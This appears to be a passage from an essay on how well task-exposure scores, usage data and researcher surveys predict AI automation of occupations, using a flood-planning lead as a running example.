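Records of use avoid some of the guesswork. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. They used an AI model to identify which of 332 work activities each conversation involved, separating what the user wanted from what the AI did. An activity counts towards an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05 per cent of use. How much it adds depends on how important it is to the occupation, how often the AI completes the user's task, and how often the AI can handle at least a moderate part of the activity.

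Suppose gathering technical information makes up 20 per cent of the flood-planning lead's work. If Copilot completes 80 per cent of requests for help with this activity and can handle a moderate part of it in half of them, the activity adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08, to the lead's score.

The resulting scores have a correlation of 0.73 with Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 predictions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So the predictions were roughly right about where people would find AI useful, though they leave about half of the variation in the scores unexplained. Earlier studies had found that well-paid occupations are much more exposed to AI, but Tomlinson and colleagues found only a weak link between exposure and wages.

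Top executives, the group that contains Frey and Osborne's model generalist, score 0.11, compared with 0.38 for media and communication workers. This is only weak evidence in favour of generalists, because construction workers score even lower, at 0.07, and low use doesn't show that AI would do the work badly. An executive, for example, may not want to discuss a merger with a free public chatbot.

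Usage data, like O\*NET, don't show how tasks are combined. If the lead asks Copilot about a by-law on Monday and river levels on Tuesday, the measure records two activities, but not who combined the answers into a recommendation. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that the "connecting glue between tasks" is part of the value of work and that their method leaves it out. Their data also come from the chatbots of 2024, before capable agents were common. Even within the nine months of data, the number of different goals that made up three-quarters of use rose from 20 to 28.

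### When the job changes around the machine

A score takes today's tasks as given, but firms often change the work to suit the machine. Frey and Osborne describe how Kiva Systems stuck barcodes on warehouse floors so that its robots could find their way without recognising their surroundings. Builders can likewise make parts of a house in a factory, where conditions stay the same. If a council always chose the cheapest legal flood scheme that met a fixed safety standard, nobody would have to weigh the evidence. The schemes might well be worse, but the lead would no longer have the task that protected the job from automation.

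The same task can also be easier to automate in one place than in another. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had an AI model judge 18,797 tasks under local conditions in each of 124 economies. The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. In low-income countries, 43 per cent of the judgements changed from exposed to not exposed when the model considered local conditions instead of American ones. The local scores were better than fixed scores at predicting how advanced firms' technology was in 11 of 12 countries, so they reflect more than the model's biases about poor countries.

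Garg and colleagues' analysis of the reasons the model gave suggests that machinery and digital records make automation easier, while dependence on local knowledge and trusted relationships makes it harder. Councils within one country may differ in the same way. For example, a lead whose town has digitised its drainage maps could be easier to replace than one who has to ask a retired engineer where the pipes run.

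Because of these omissions, scores usually exaggerate how easily AI could replace a person. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, argue that the omissions can also make scores understate it. An AI agent that plans the steps towards a goal and checks the result coordinates the tasks itself, whereas forecasters tend to assume that AI will take over tasks one at a time and leave a person to coordinate them. In Gupta and Kumar's hypothetical example, agents do a bookkeeper's monthly accounts 80 per cent as well as a person, and one reviewer corrects the errors of fifty agents. The firm would then have little reason to find other work for its bookkeepers.

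This is a serious objection to relying on the glue between tasks, but Gupta and Kumar's numbers do little to support it. They estimate that 93 per cent of 236 occupations in fields such as finance, law and health will pass the "moderate risk" threshold of 0.35 in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. An occupation's risk score is the product of AI's ability at its tasks, the extent to which an agent can do them without human coordination, and the spread of AI in the region. They assume the last factor will reach about 0.91 by 2030, so an occupation passes the threshold if the product of the first two is only about 0.38.

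Gupta and Kumar estimate the need for human coordination by searching task descriptions for words such as "negotiate", "mediate" and "crisis". The lead's most difficult task, "Meet residents, weigh the evidence and recommend a scheme", contains none of the words they list, so the method would probably treat it as one that an agent can do without human coordination. They admit that their keywords miss such cases. Finding out whether agents can take over the coordination requires tests of long, open-ended work, on which agents have so far done much worse than on set problems.

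### Why past stability is weak evidence

Nearly all occupations have survived since 1950. At the rate Bessen found, automation would eliminate about one of the roughly 1,000 occupations in O\*NET in the next twenty years. This is less reassuring than it seems, because machines could learn to do most tasks while very few occupations disappear. Suppose every occupation has the same number of tasks and machines learn them in random order. The table shows the share of occupations in which machines can do every task.

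| Share of all tasks machines can do | Occupations with 5 tasks | Occupations with 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | almost none |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

If every occupation had 20 tasks and machines became able to do tasks in random order, almost no occupations would disappear until machines could do about 80 per cent of all tasks. Most occupations would then become fully automatable during the last fifth of the progress. In reality, the order isn't random, and employers don't always automate a job that machines can do. But the calculation shows that losing only one occupation to automation in sixty years is compatible with either a permanent or a temporary human role.

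Past predictions of what machines can't do have been unreliable. In 2013 Frey and Osborne gave roofers a 90 per cent probability of automation and computer programmers 48 per cent. Since then, AI has made far more progress on programming than on roofing, as Dominski and colleagues' scores show. Frey and Osborne also expected social and creative tasks to remain hard to automate for another decade or two. But 80,000 Hours observes that people now commonly use AI for therapy, and that it is surprisingly good at some kinds of idea generation.

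Forecasters have also overestimated how quickly machines would improve. Frey and Osborne recall that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that a machine would match an average person's general intelligence within three to eight years.

AI weaknesses can disappear within months, so a list of safe human skills may soon need revising. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a player works out unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. People could solve all of the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to results that Mowshowitz quotes.

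The 100 per cent score came from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, so part of the result depends on how people prepare the system for the test, much as Kiva's robots depended on barcodes. The test environments also have definite solutions, but flood planning doesn't. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore poor evidence that AI will soon match the lead's judgement, though it is better evidence that AI's weakness at a skill this year can't be used to predict much about its ability next year.

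### Why researchers give tasks and occupations different dates

AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, 69 years later.

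This is strange, because it is hard to see which occupation would be left once machines could do every task better and more cheaply. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would do.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they point out differences between the questions. The question about all occupations followed questions about particular ones, which may have made respondents think of difficult cases. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also feel that an occupation is more than its tasks. When asked about an occupation, they may picture the lead facing a hall full of angry residents rather than a task such as running a river model.

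The dates are also unstable. A year earlier, a similar survey gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the task date became 13 years earlier and the occupation date 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the two surveys. AI has improved a lot since 2023, and researchers would probably give earlier dates today. A forecast that can shift by almost 50 years in one year is of little help to someone deciding whether to spend fifteen years learning four fields.

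A better survey could ask researchers both questions with the same assumptions and in random order. If the gap closed, it would have come from the wording. If it remained, many researchers would seem to believe that jobs contain something that lists of tasks leave out. The next step would be to ask them what that is and whether they expect AI to learn it.
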